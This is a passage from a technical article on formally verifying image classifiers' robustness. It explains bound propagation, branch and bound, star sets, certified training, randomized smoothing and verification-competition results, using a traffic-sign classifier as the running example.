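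The sum of these terms over all variables and clauses is never negative and equals zero exactly at a solution of the puzzle. If the sum is treated as a margin, it stays positive for all inputs between 0 and 1 only if the puzzle has no solution. Staying positive over this range is a local robustness property, with radius 0.5 around a uniformly grey image. The hard cases therefore include the kind of question that engineers ask about classifiers, and they occur even in networks with one hidden layer.

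No complete verifier runs in polynomial time on all networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. One counterexample image refutes a property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once, but a proof that no counterexample exists can be much harder to check because it may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, including those built to encode puzzles, so it doesn't imply that a particular sign classifier is hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, and the same argument works if only the number of unstable ReLUs is limited. Ten unstable ReLUs require at most 1,024 linear programs, but a hundred could require about 10³⁰. The winning sign classifier would have 234,300 ReLUs with one after every convolution output and every hidden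 fully connected unit. The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the image and the radius, so the same network may be easy to verify at a radius of 1/255 and far too hard at 8/255.

In practice, verification can take far less work than the worst case. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations, but splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the states of all the others. Even so, proving one property for 41 networks took 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing, and the proof timed out for four more networks.

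### Replacing ReLU with straight lines

An incomplete verifier can be fast on every network because it is allowed to give no answer. The most widely used kind encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

$$s\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The verifier works backwards from the margin to the pixels. It replaces each ReLU output with its lower line if the output has a positive weight in the margin, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. This produces a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin, and the formula for linear functions gives its minimum.

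In the three-pixel network, only ReLU(z₂) needs a line:

$$m \;\ge\; x_1 - x_2 + s\,(x_2 - x_3) - 0.15 \;=\; x_1 - (1-s)\,x_2 - s\,x_3 - 0.15 \;\ge\; -0.05 + 0.1\,s$$

With slope s = 0, the bound is −0.05, the same as with intervals. With s = 1, it is +0.05, which proves the property. At that slope x₂ cancels out, so the bound no longer depends on the shared pixel having two contradictory values.

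The best slope depends on the property as well as on the unit. If the margin were ReLU(z₂) + 0.05, which is never below 0.05, the same line would give a bound of 0.05 − 0.1s, so s = 0 would prove the property and s = 1 would not.

The α-CROWN method therefore searches for good slopes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description by the method's developers, who improve the slopes step by step with gradient ascent, the reverse of the procedure used to reduce errors in training. They optimise the bounds on the hidden layers at the same time, because l and u determine the upper lines. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point and the result is still sound. Each step takes roughly as much computation as a few passes through the network, and a graphics processor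 can work on many problems at once.

Sometimes no slope gives a proof. Add a unit that uses the same filter with a constant of −0.1, and let the margin be

$$m' = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - 0.1) + 0.03$$

The first ReLU's output is never smaller than the second's, so m′ is at least 0.03. The second unit's input lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its upper line is 0.5z₂ + 0.05. The verifier obtains m′ ≥ (s − 0.5)z₂ − 0.02. Since z₂ can have either sign, the best choice is s = 0.5, which guarantees only that m′ ≥ −0.02.

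### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes such a method complete by dividing the problem until the lines are accurate enough. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe the loop behind most modern verifiers. With a check for false alarms added, it runs as follows:

1. Put the original problem on a list.
2. Take a problem from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, this part is done.
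3. Otherwise, run the network on the image where the bound is lowest. If the true margin there is zero or negative, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If that image was a false alarm, choose an unstable ReLU and put two problems on the list, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero.
5. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, the property holds. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

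Suppose the verifier starts on the three-pixel network with s = 0 and gets a lower bound of −0.05 on the margin. The bound is lowest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.6, for any x₃. The network's actual margin at (0.7, 0.6, 0.5) is 0.05, so this point is not a counterexample and the verifier splits on z₂.

In the branch z₂ ≥ 0, ReLU(z₂) equals z₂, so the margin is x₁ − x₃ − 0.15. This is at least 0.05, so this branch is verified.

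In the branch z₂ ≤ 0, ReLU(z₂) is 0 and the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.15. Its minimum over the whole box is again −0.05, although no ReLU is approximated any more. This is because the calculation leaves out the condition z₂ ≤ 0. The image that gives the minimum has x₂ = 0.6, where z₂ is at least 0.1, so it is outside this branch.

The remedy is to add the condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Inside the branch, βz₂ is never positive, so adding it can only lower the value:

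$$m \;\ge\; x_1 - x_2 - 0.15 + \beta\,(x_2 - x_3) \;\ge\; -0.05 + 0.1\,\beta \qquad (0 \le \beta \le 1)$$

With β = 1, the bound is +0.05, which proves the second branch too. The added term is positive for images outside the branch, so they no longer pull the minimum below zero. Raising β to 2 brings the bound back to −0.05, so the verifier has to tune β, just as it tunes the slopes.

Earlier verifiers handled the split conditions by solving a linear program for each subproblem, which is slow. β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, avoids this step. They report that it is up to a thousand times faster than those verifiers, and that stopping it early still gives a valid bound.

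Setting s = 1 proves the original three-pixel property directly, but the second margin, m′, needs a split on the sign of z₂. If z₂ ≤ 0, both of its units output zero and m′ is 0.03. If z₂ ≥ 0, the second unit's input lies between −0.1 and 0.2, so its upper line is ⅔z₂. This gives m′ ≥ ⅓z₂ + 0.03, which is at least 0.03 because z₂ ≥ 0.

The loop always ends if it has enough time. Once it has fixed the sign of every unstable unit, the margin and all the conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the exact minimum margin. With k unstable units, there are at most 2ᵏ such cases.

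The order in which a verifier takes subproblems from the list can greatly affect its running time if a counterexample exists. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) give priority to deeply split subproblems with strongly negative bounds, where a real counterexample is more likely. They report speedups of up to 80 times on CIFAR-10 problems and say the method was particularly effective when the property was false. The order matters much less for a true property, because the verifier has to finish every branch.

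Engineers often repeat the search with different radii to find the largest one they can prove. Elsaleh and colleagues save work by storing the combinations of active and inactive units that cannot contain a counterexample. A combination ruled out at ε = 0.1 is also ruled out at 0.05, because the smaller box lies inside the larger. They measured a modest speedup of up to 1.9 times.

A verifier can also reduce the number of branches with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real input satisfies but that exclude some of the impossible combinations the relaxation allows. For m′, the inequality ReLU(z₂) ≥ ReLU(z₂ − 0.1) gives the bound 0.03 without any split. Lines drawn separately for each unit cannot express this inequality because it links two units. Kaulen and colleagues list two methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, that add cuts to the straight-line bounds. For mixed-integer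 programs, *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the tightest possible linear description of a single ReLU. The number of inequalities grows exponentially, so the solver adds only those that its current solution violates. On smaller digit-classification problems, this was about seven times faster than using Gurobi's standard cuts. Valid cuts keep a verifier sound, but finding them takes time and each one enlarges the problem.

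### Propagating sets of images

Another family of verifiers starts from the image box and computes the set of values that each layer can produce. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a tool built on star sets, which have the form

$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\Big\}$$

Here c is a central point, the generators vᵢ are directions of change, and the inequalities Pα ≤ q limit how far the set extends in each direction. For the three-pixel box, c is the original image and each generator changes one pixel by 0.1, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1. A linear layer acts on c and on each generator separately, without losing accuracy. After the convolution, the centre is (0.3, 0.1) and the generators are (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). The star preserves the shared dependence of z₁ and z₂ on α₂, which intervals lose.

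At an unstable ReLU, the exact version splits the star in two. One part keeps the points with z₂ ≥ 0, or equivalently α₃ − α₂ ≤ 1. The other keeps the points with α₃ − α₂ ≥ 1 and sets their second coordinate to zero. A linear program over each part finds a smallest margin of 0.05. These are the same two cases as in branch and bound, and the number of cases can again double with each unstable unit. The approximate version keeps a single star and adds a new variable for the ReLU output, bounded by straight lines. It also gives 0.05 here, but on other networks it may fail to prove a true property.

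ImageStar is the same construction with c and the generators stored as images, so the tool can apply an ordinary convolution to each. The computing resources needed depend heavily on the number of generators. A box around a 48 × 48 colour image needs 6,912 generators, which together would hold 1.2 billion numbers after the first convolution of the winning sign classifier. The fading-light specification x + b needs only one generator, a uniform image. Star sets therefore suit disturbances with few degrees of freedom much better than independent changes to every pixel.

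A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1, so it doesn't require linear programs. At an unstable ReLU, the usual method bounds the output by two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). For z₂ this slope is 0.75, and the lower bound on the margin is −0.05 + 0.075 = 0.025, which is enough for a proof. The fixed slope makes zonotopes quick to compute but less accurate than lines with optimised slopes. Tools such as CORA and PyRAT, which Kaulen and colleagues also describe, combine zonotopes with splitting.

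The table compares the methods on the three-pixel network. In it, k is the number of unstable units. All the methods are sound in exact arithmetic.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Complete | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.05 | No | About two passes through the network |
| Zonotope | 0.025 | No | One pass per generator |
| α-CROWN | 0.05 | No | Repeated passes while the slopes improve |
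| Approximate star set | 0.05 | No | Linear programs that grow with each unstable unit |
| Exact star set | 0.05 | Yes | Up to 2ᵏ sets |
| Mixed-integer program | 0.05 | Yes | Up to 2ᵏ linear programs |
| Reluplex | Proves m > 0 without a bound | Yes | Up to 2ᵏ simplex searches |
| Branch and bound with β-CROWN | 0.05 | Yes | Up to 2ᵏ subproblems, each cheap to bound |

In practice, verifiers round numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex doesn't guarantee soundness when it uses floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with a hidden fault that one mixed-integer verifier missed because of rounding.

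### Proved, refuted or unknown

Most verifiers search for an image that violates the property. They return "UNSAT" if no such image exists, which proves the property, and "SAT" if they find a counterexample.

If the proof succeeds and the specification used the true label, the engineer counts the image towards certified accuracy. A larger radius may also be provable. For the three-pixel network, the smallest margin is 0.01 at ε = 0.12 and falls to zero at ε = 0.125.

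At ε = 0.15, the verifier returns a counterexample such as (0.65, 0.55, 0.55), where the margin is −0.05. The engineer should first run this image through the classifier independently of the verifier. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers of the verification competition likewise ignore the output values that a tool reports and recompute them from its image. A camera that stores whole numbers may be unable to produce the exact pixel values, so the engineer should also round them to the nearest 1/255 and run the image again. If the error disappears, other images that the camera can produce may still be counterexamples.

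Someone then needs to look at the image, because the specification may be too broad, as with the faint 30 sign. If the original sign is still easy to recognize, the network has a real weakness, and the usual response is to retrain it. Xu and colleagues added 300 counterexamples to the training data of their digit classifier. Accuracy on other counterexamples made in the same way rose from 0% to 99.65%, while accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed. The network had learned to handle that kind of image, but the engineer still has to run the verifier on the retrained network, because the old proofs do not apply to it.

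A result of "unknown" is not evidence for or against the property. Interval arithmetic returns it for the three-pixel network at ε = 0.1, where the property is true, and would also return it at ε = 0.15, where the property is false. The engineer can search for a counterexample with a fast attack, switch to a method with tighter bounds, allow more time or reduce the radius. The tool NNV automates part of this by trying a fixed number of sample images first, then increasingly precise approximations, and finally the exact method.

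Until one of these succeeds, the image counts as uncertified. Suppose a verifier proves the property for 80 of 100 images, refutes it for 12 and leaves 8 unknown. The true number of robust images is then between 80 and 88. If a report gives only the 80, readers cannot tell how many of the other 20 images the network fails on and how many the verifier could not decide. A complete verifier can sometimes remove this uncertainty. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a proof for all the others.

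An "unknown" verdict is still much better than a wrong proof. The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94% of the time. In a safety case the penalty should arguably be higher, because an engineer who has a proof may stop looking for the failure.

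## How large a classifier can be certified, and at what cost in accuracy

The largest image classifier in the verification competition is VGG-16, a convolutional network with 138 million weights and constants. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the best verifier solved all 18 problems about it, proving 17 properties and finding a counterexample to the other. The same verifier found no proofs for three traffic-sign classifiers about a hundredth of that size. Whether a classifier can be certified therefore depends less on size alone than on how much the specification allows the image to change and how the developers trained the network.

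### The competition's image problems

Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN, which combines the straight-line bounds and the branch and bound described above, won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by a newcomer, Vibecheck, then PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

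The ranking favors tools that can handle many sets of problems, because the best tool on each set gets 100 points, the others get a proportional share, and a tool that skips the set gets none. An engineer with one classifier to verify learns more from the counts for similar networks. The table lists α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on five sets of image problems.

| Networks | Weights and constants | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
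|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are sets of small colour photographs in 100 and 200 classes. The residual networks used for them have 17 or 19 convolutional layers, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18. The time limit was 100 seconds per image. NeuralSAT and PyRAT did worse on both sets. NeuralSAT reported 87 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 116 on TinyImageNet, while PyRAT reported 61 and 68. NNV reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, but they cannot all be right, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200 problems.

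The VGG-16 row doesn't establish that verifiers can handle a network of this size when the whole image changes. Some of its specifications let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input numbers change. If only one pixel can change, few units deep in the network are likely to be unstable, however many weights it has. Kaulen and colleagues don't break the 17 proofs down by the number of pixels that could change.

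Vision transformers are hard to verify even when they are small. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, using weights that it computes from the image. This involves multiplications and exponentials of quantities that all depend on the input, which are harder to bound than ReLU. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and the radius is only 1/255, but 75 of the 200 problems remained undecided after 100 seconds each.

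The traffic-sign networks are the most similar to the classifier in this account. Their designers restricted nearly all the weights to −1 or +1 so that they could run on cheap, low-power hardware. Two of the networks label 95–96% of the German test signs correctly, and the third labels 82% correctly. The 45 problems cover nine photographs at five radii, and a counterexample at radius 1 is also a counterexample at every larger radius. All but two of the problems were refuted, so at least seven of the nine photographs must have a counterexample at radius 1, which is apparently one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

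About one of the nine may have been misclassified from the start, given the networks' error rates. The rest are real weaknesses. A likely cause is the sign function these networks use in place of ReLU. It jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so a tiny change in a unit's input can reverse its output.

The 2026 competition reused all five sets with the same number of problems. It also added a sixth set called "challenging certified training", with six networks and 60 problems.

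### Why the solved share is not certified accuracy

α,β-CROWN proved 62.5% of the vision-transformer problems, but that is not the networks' certified accuracy. As with the CIFAR-100 set, the team that supplied the problems left out the images that a simple bound could already verify. Here they also removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network.

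Suppose a network misclassifies 300 of 1,000 test images (these numbers are invented). Of the other 700, a simple method verifies 400, an attack refutes 100, and 200 remain. If a verifier proves 125 of those 200, the filtered set, it scores 62.5% on that set, and the certified accuracy is (400 + 125) / 1,000, or 52.5%. Now suppose a second network also misclassifies 300 images, but the simple method verifies only 100 and the attack refutes 400. The verifier again proves 125 of the remaining 200 and scores 62.5%, but the certified accuracy is only 22.5%.

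The residual-network sets are filtered less heavily. Their suppliers kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, to catch tools that "prove" false properties. Filtering makes sense for a competition, since problems that every tool solves don't help rank the tools. One 2026 entrant, SuperSimple, was built partly to identify these easy problems. It runs a standard attack, then computes straight-line bounds without branching, and it still came ninth of 13.

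Competition results can also overstate how well a tool will work in practice. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) points out that developers see the benchmarks beforehand and can adapt their tools to them, whereas most engineers run a verifier with its default settings. König tested eight verifiers with their default settings, most of them from the 2021 and 2022 competitions. On 2,500 problems about ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN solved 1,828, while a lower-ranked competitor, BaDNB, solved 2,332. On handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN did better, solving 2,247 problems to BaDNB's 1,188. An engineer whose first tool fails to find a proof therefore has reason to try another.

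### Why ordinary networks resist proof

A verifier can fail to prove robustness because its bounds are too loose or because the property is false. More computing time helps only in the first case. König's experiment suggests how common each case is. It used a radius of 0.012, or about 3/255, and allowed each verifier up to an hour per problem. The table combines the results of the three tools that use graphics processors.

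| Images | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,500 | 2,180 | 128 | 192 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,500 | 102 | 2,262 | 136 |

On the photographs, about 90% of the properties were false and only 5% were undecided, so faster verifiers could have raised the number of proofs to 238 at most. Some of the refutations may be images that the network misclassified even without a perturbation, because König apparently did not remove them. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks, 16 had some form of robustness training, though often for a smaller radius than 3/255.

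Digits are easier to certify than photographs because they are nearly black and white, so a change of three steps in 255 is tiny compared with the contrast between a stroke and its background. Photographs contain faint textures that help distinguish the classes, and ordinary training rewards the network for using them, including those that a change of three steps can erase or imitate.

Loose bounds are the other obstacle. If a unit has 147 inputs with weights of size 0.05, the uncertainty in its output can be 147 × 0.05 = 7.35 times the uncertainty in each input. Three such layers multiply it by about 400, so interval arithmetic turns ±2/255 in the pixels into about ±3.1. This easily exceeds a typical margin, even if no real image in the box comes close to changing the label. Better bounds reduce the overestimate, but wide intervals also leave many units unstable, which can make an exact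 proof infeasible.

### Training a network to be provable

Certified training addresses both problems by putting the verifier's bound into the quantity that training minimises, the loss. For a single image, the ordinary loss is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-(s_y - s_k)}\Big)$$

where y is the correct class and s the scores. It is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax score, and it shrinks as the correct class pulls ahead. Interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues developed in 2018, replaces each difference s_y − s_k by its lowest possible value over the box around the image, computed with intervals. Training then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case as well as the result on the original image.

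If this new loss falls below log 2 (about 0.69), every lower bound is positive, so the network is provably robust on that image. Developers usually start with a radius of zero and widen the box gradually, because the bounds of an untrained network are too loose to guide training.

Intervals are quick to compute, but they include combinations of values that no image produces, and training the network to guard against these combinations lowers its accuracy. Later methods reduce this drop in accuracy. Some propagate a smaller box around an image that an attack has found. Others train mainly on attacked images and give the interval loss a small weight. The developers of α,β-CROWN trained one of the competition's vision transformers this way, with a weight of 0.01. After training, a stronger verifier can certify many images that intervals alone could not.

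The developers of the competition's residual networks also trained them to be easier to verify, using a linear bound called CROWN. The 100 proofs on CIFAR-100 therefore show what verification can achieve on networks trained for it, and fewer proofs would succeed on ordinary networks of the same size.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues published some of the strongest results for CIFAR-10 in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). The table compares their rounded results with those of an ordinary network. Later methods may have improved on them.

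| Training | Radius | Correct on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2/255 or 8/255 | about 95% | close to 0% |
| Certified | 2/255 | about 80% | about 63% |
| Certified | 8/255 | about 53% | about 35% |

At 2/255, the error rate on unchanged images is four times the ordinary network's. At 8/255, the network is wrong on almost half of all images. Part of this loss may be unavoidable. The faint 30 sign described earlier can turn into a faint 80 within eight steps, so its box overlaps the box of a real faint 80. No classifier can be certified on both signs, and training for both will sacrifice one of them.

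Whether certified training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often someone alters the images. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of them by up to 2/255, and the ordinary network misclassifies all of those. Its overall error rate is then 0.05(1 − q) + q, while the certified network's is at most 0.20(1 − q) + 0.37q. The two are equal at about q = 0.19, so certified training guarantees a lower error rate only if the attacker alters more than about 19% of the images.

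This calculation treats all errors as equal. An attacker would choose the most harmful ones, such as a 30 sign read as an 80, which lowers the threshold. Traffic signs were designed to be told apart, so they are easier to classify than the photographs in CIFAR-10, and certified training may reduce accuracy less on them. A developer would have to measure this on the actual signs.

### Randomized smoothing

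A different approach avoids computing bounds through the network altogether. It builds a new classifier from the old one by adding random noise to the image many times and taking a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For one image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, and classify the result.
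2. Repeat this for a small batch of noisy copies, and note the most common class.
3. Classify a larger, fresh batch and count how often that class appears.
4. From this count, compute p, a lower confidence bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that get this class.
5. If p is above one half, certify the class within the radius below. Otherwise, give no answer.

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

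A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Moving the image by a distance r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations, so some copies that used to get the majority class may now get another. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, and the majority's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument doesn't depend on the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size or type.

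The result is statistical, because nobody can classify all possible noisy copies. If the confidence level is 99.9%, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius, even if every copy gets the same class. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
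| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. Going from 100 copies to 100,000 takes a thousand times more computing but raises the radius only from 0.38 to 0.95, so a larger radius usually requires more noise. But noise hides detail that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed network classified 67% of unchanged images correctly with σ = 0.25, and only 44% with σ = 1. A comparable ordinary network reaches about 76%.

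Their best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was 49%. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised it to 71% by putting a separate network that removes noise in front of a strong existing classifier, which did not need retraining. This is far beyond what verifiers have achieved on ImageNet, but the guarantee is weak against changes to every pixel. If all 150,528 numbers in an image change by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only about 0.0013, a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

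The same conversion for a sign of 48 × 48 pixels gives a less extreme result. Changing all 6,912 numbers by ε moves the image by 83ε, so the radius of 0.58 covers every change of up to about 1.8/255 per number. It also covers a change of 148/255 to one number if the others stay the same. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per number would require a radius of 2.6. That radius cannot be certified with σ = 0.25, because p would have to be closer to 1 than any feasible number of copies could establish.

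### Three routes for the sign classifier

A developer who wants robustness certificates for the sign classifier can verify it as it is, retrain it for certification or smooth it.

| | Verify as it is | Retrain, then verify | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, for each box or other specified set | Certain, for each box | Statistical, for each Euclidean ball |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | Unaffected | Lower, especially at large radii | Lower, especially with strong noise |
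| Likely number of certificates | Few for boxes around ordinary networks | Many near the training radius | Many at small radii |
| Extra computing on the road | None | None | Hundreds or thousands of classifications per image |

Verifying the existing network takes the least work to try. A fast attack at 1/255 takes minutes, and if it succeeds on most test images, as the results for the binarised networks suggest it might, no verifier can prove the network robust on those images. The developer can still try to prove robustness to changes described by only one or two numbers, as in the fading-light specification. An ordinary network may pass these tests even if it fails on every box.

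Retraining makes sense if someone can realistically alter the image data between the camera and the classifier. The radius should be no larger than that threat requires, because accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. The retrained network is a new classifier, so the developer has to repeat the accuracy tests, especially on faint and distant signs, where certified training probably reduces accuracy the most.

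Smoothing is most useful for a network that is too large for a verifier. The guarantee applies to the vote, so the car must run the vote on every image. The winning sign classifier described earlier needs about 126 million multiplications per image. With 1,000 noisy copies of each image and 30 images per second, it needs 3.8 trillion multiplications per second. A modern graphics processor can manage this, but it is a lot of computation for a speed-limit display. The classifier also needs either retraining on noisy signs or a noise-removing network in front of it, because the noise at σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 steps.

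If nobody can tamper with a camera's data, the case for retraining or smoothing is weak. Both would add errors on the ordinary signs the car encounters every day, in order to prevent errors on altered images it may never receive.

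## Checking that the proof covers the deployed program

Any proof can mislead in two ways. The verifier is a large program and may contain an error, so the property it "proved" may be false. The property may also be true of the saved network while the deployed program computes something slightly different.

### Problems with known answers

Running the network once on a claimed counterexample shows whether it is real. A false proof is much harder to catch, because a counterexample may exist even if no tool finds one. Researchers therefore build test problems whose answers they know in advance.

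Kaulen and colleagues used SoundnessBench in the 2025 competition. It has 50 problems, and every property in it is false, so any claimed proof is an error. Its designers hid counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but also claimed to have proved 12 of the properties, and CORA found none and claimed to have proved 18.

The SAT ReLU benchmark tests whether a verifier misses counterexamples that exist or reports ones that don't. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random 3SAT problem with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the problems have a solution, which means the network has a counterexample, and half have none. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each classified all 100 correctly.

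NeuralSAT and CORA made no errors on the SAT ReLU set but 30 between them on SoundnessBench. One possible reason is that the SAT ReLU networks are fully connected with a single hidden layer, while SoundnessBench includes convolutions. An assessor should test a verifier on layers like those of the actual classifier. Even if the verifier gives no false proofs on 50 false properties, its error rate on similar problems could still be up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

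### How a tolerance of one millionth changed the count

Kaulen and colleagues used two rules to count wrong verdicts in the main part of the competition. The counts include claimed counterexamples that came without a valid image.

| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |
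| Total | 62 | 495 |

Under zero tolerance, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property when the organisers run it on their own computer. The second rule also accepts an image that comes within 0.000001 of a violation. The organisers added it because they had found that rounding made some images violate a property on one machine but not on another. Each additional counterexample this rule accepts can contradict another tool's proof.

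SobolBox accounts for most of the total. It samples inputs and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such verdicts unsound. Without SobolBox, the count rises from 7 to 58. The increase includes the 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench, which earned points under zero tolerance, and 19 of NNV's proofs on the CIFAR-100 photographs.

Some of the other extra "errors" may be correct proofs. If the smallest margin in a box is 0.0000005, the property is true, but the looser rule accepts an image with that margin as a counterexample. This could explain PyRAT's two penalties, both on the MetaRoom images. Errors on SoundnessBench are not in doubt, because its designers know the answers. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore scoring such problems against the known answers.

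### Proofs that a second program can check

A proof certificate is a record of a proof that a much smaller, independent program checks step by step. It can establish that a particular proof is right, whereas tests can only reveal that a verifier makes errors.

A certificate for the three-pixel network described earlier could consist of a split on the sign of z₂ and the multiplier β = 1 for the branch z₂ ≤ 0. The checker first confirms that z₁ is never negative in the box and that the two branches cover every image. It then recalculates the lower bound on the margin in each branch. Both bounds are 0.05, so the property holds.

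The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found β, so an error in that search can't make the checker accept a false proof. The checker can also use exact fractions, which avoids rounding.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof certificates to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They report that Marabou produced them in almost all cases, with little extra running time, on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each.

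Storage becomes a problem for larger networks. The competition-winning sign classifier has 234,300 ReLUs, so a certificate that holds one 8-byte number per ReLU would need 1.9 megabytes for each branch. A proof with 10,000 branches would need 19 gigabytes for a single photograph. The certificate could instead record only the splits and leave the checker to recompute the bounds, but that makes the checker slower and more complicated. The 2025 competition did not require certificates for proofs. Kaulen and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

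### The order of additions

A certificate proves a property of the network as a mathematical function on real numbers. The car's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation.

Double precision keeps 53 significant binary digits. Above 2⁵³, it can store only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. The same three numbers therefore have two different sums:

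$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

A unit in a convolutional network may add thousands of products. The file that stores the network usually doesn't fix the order of addition, so the hardware and its software libraries determine it. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small processors and may combine their results in a different order from one run to the next. The order can also depend on how many images the program handles at once. Some libraries compute convolutions by a different formula, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but rounds differently.

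*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a property that holds in exact arithmetic but fails because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. In single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003.

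### A sound bound that misses the program's answer

To account for their own rounding errors, many verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval between them always contains the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this interval can fail to contain the result the deployed program computes.

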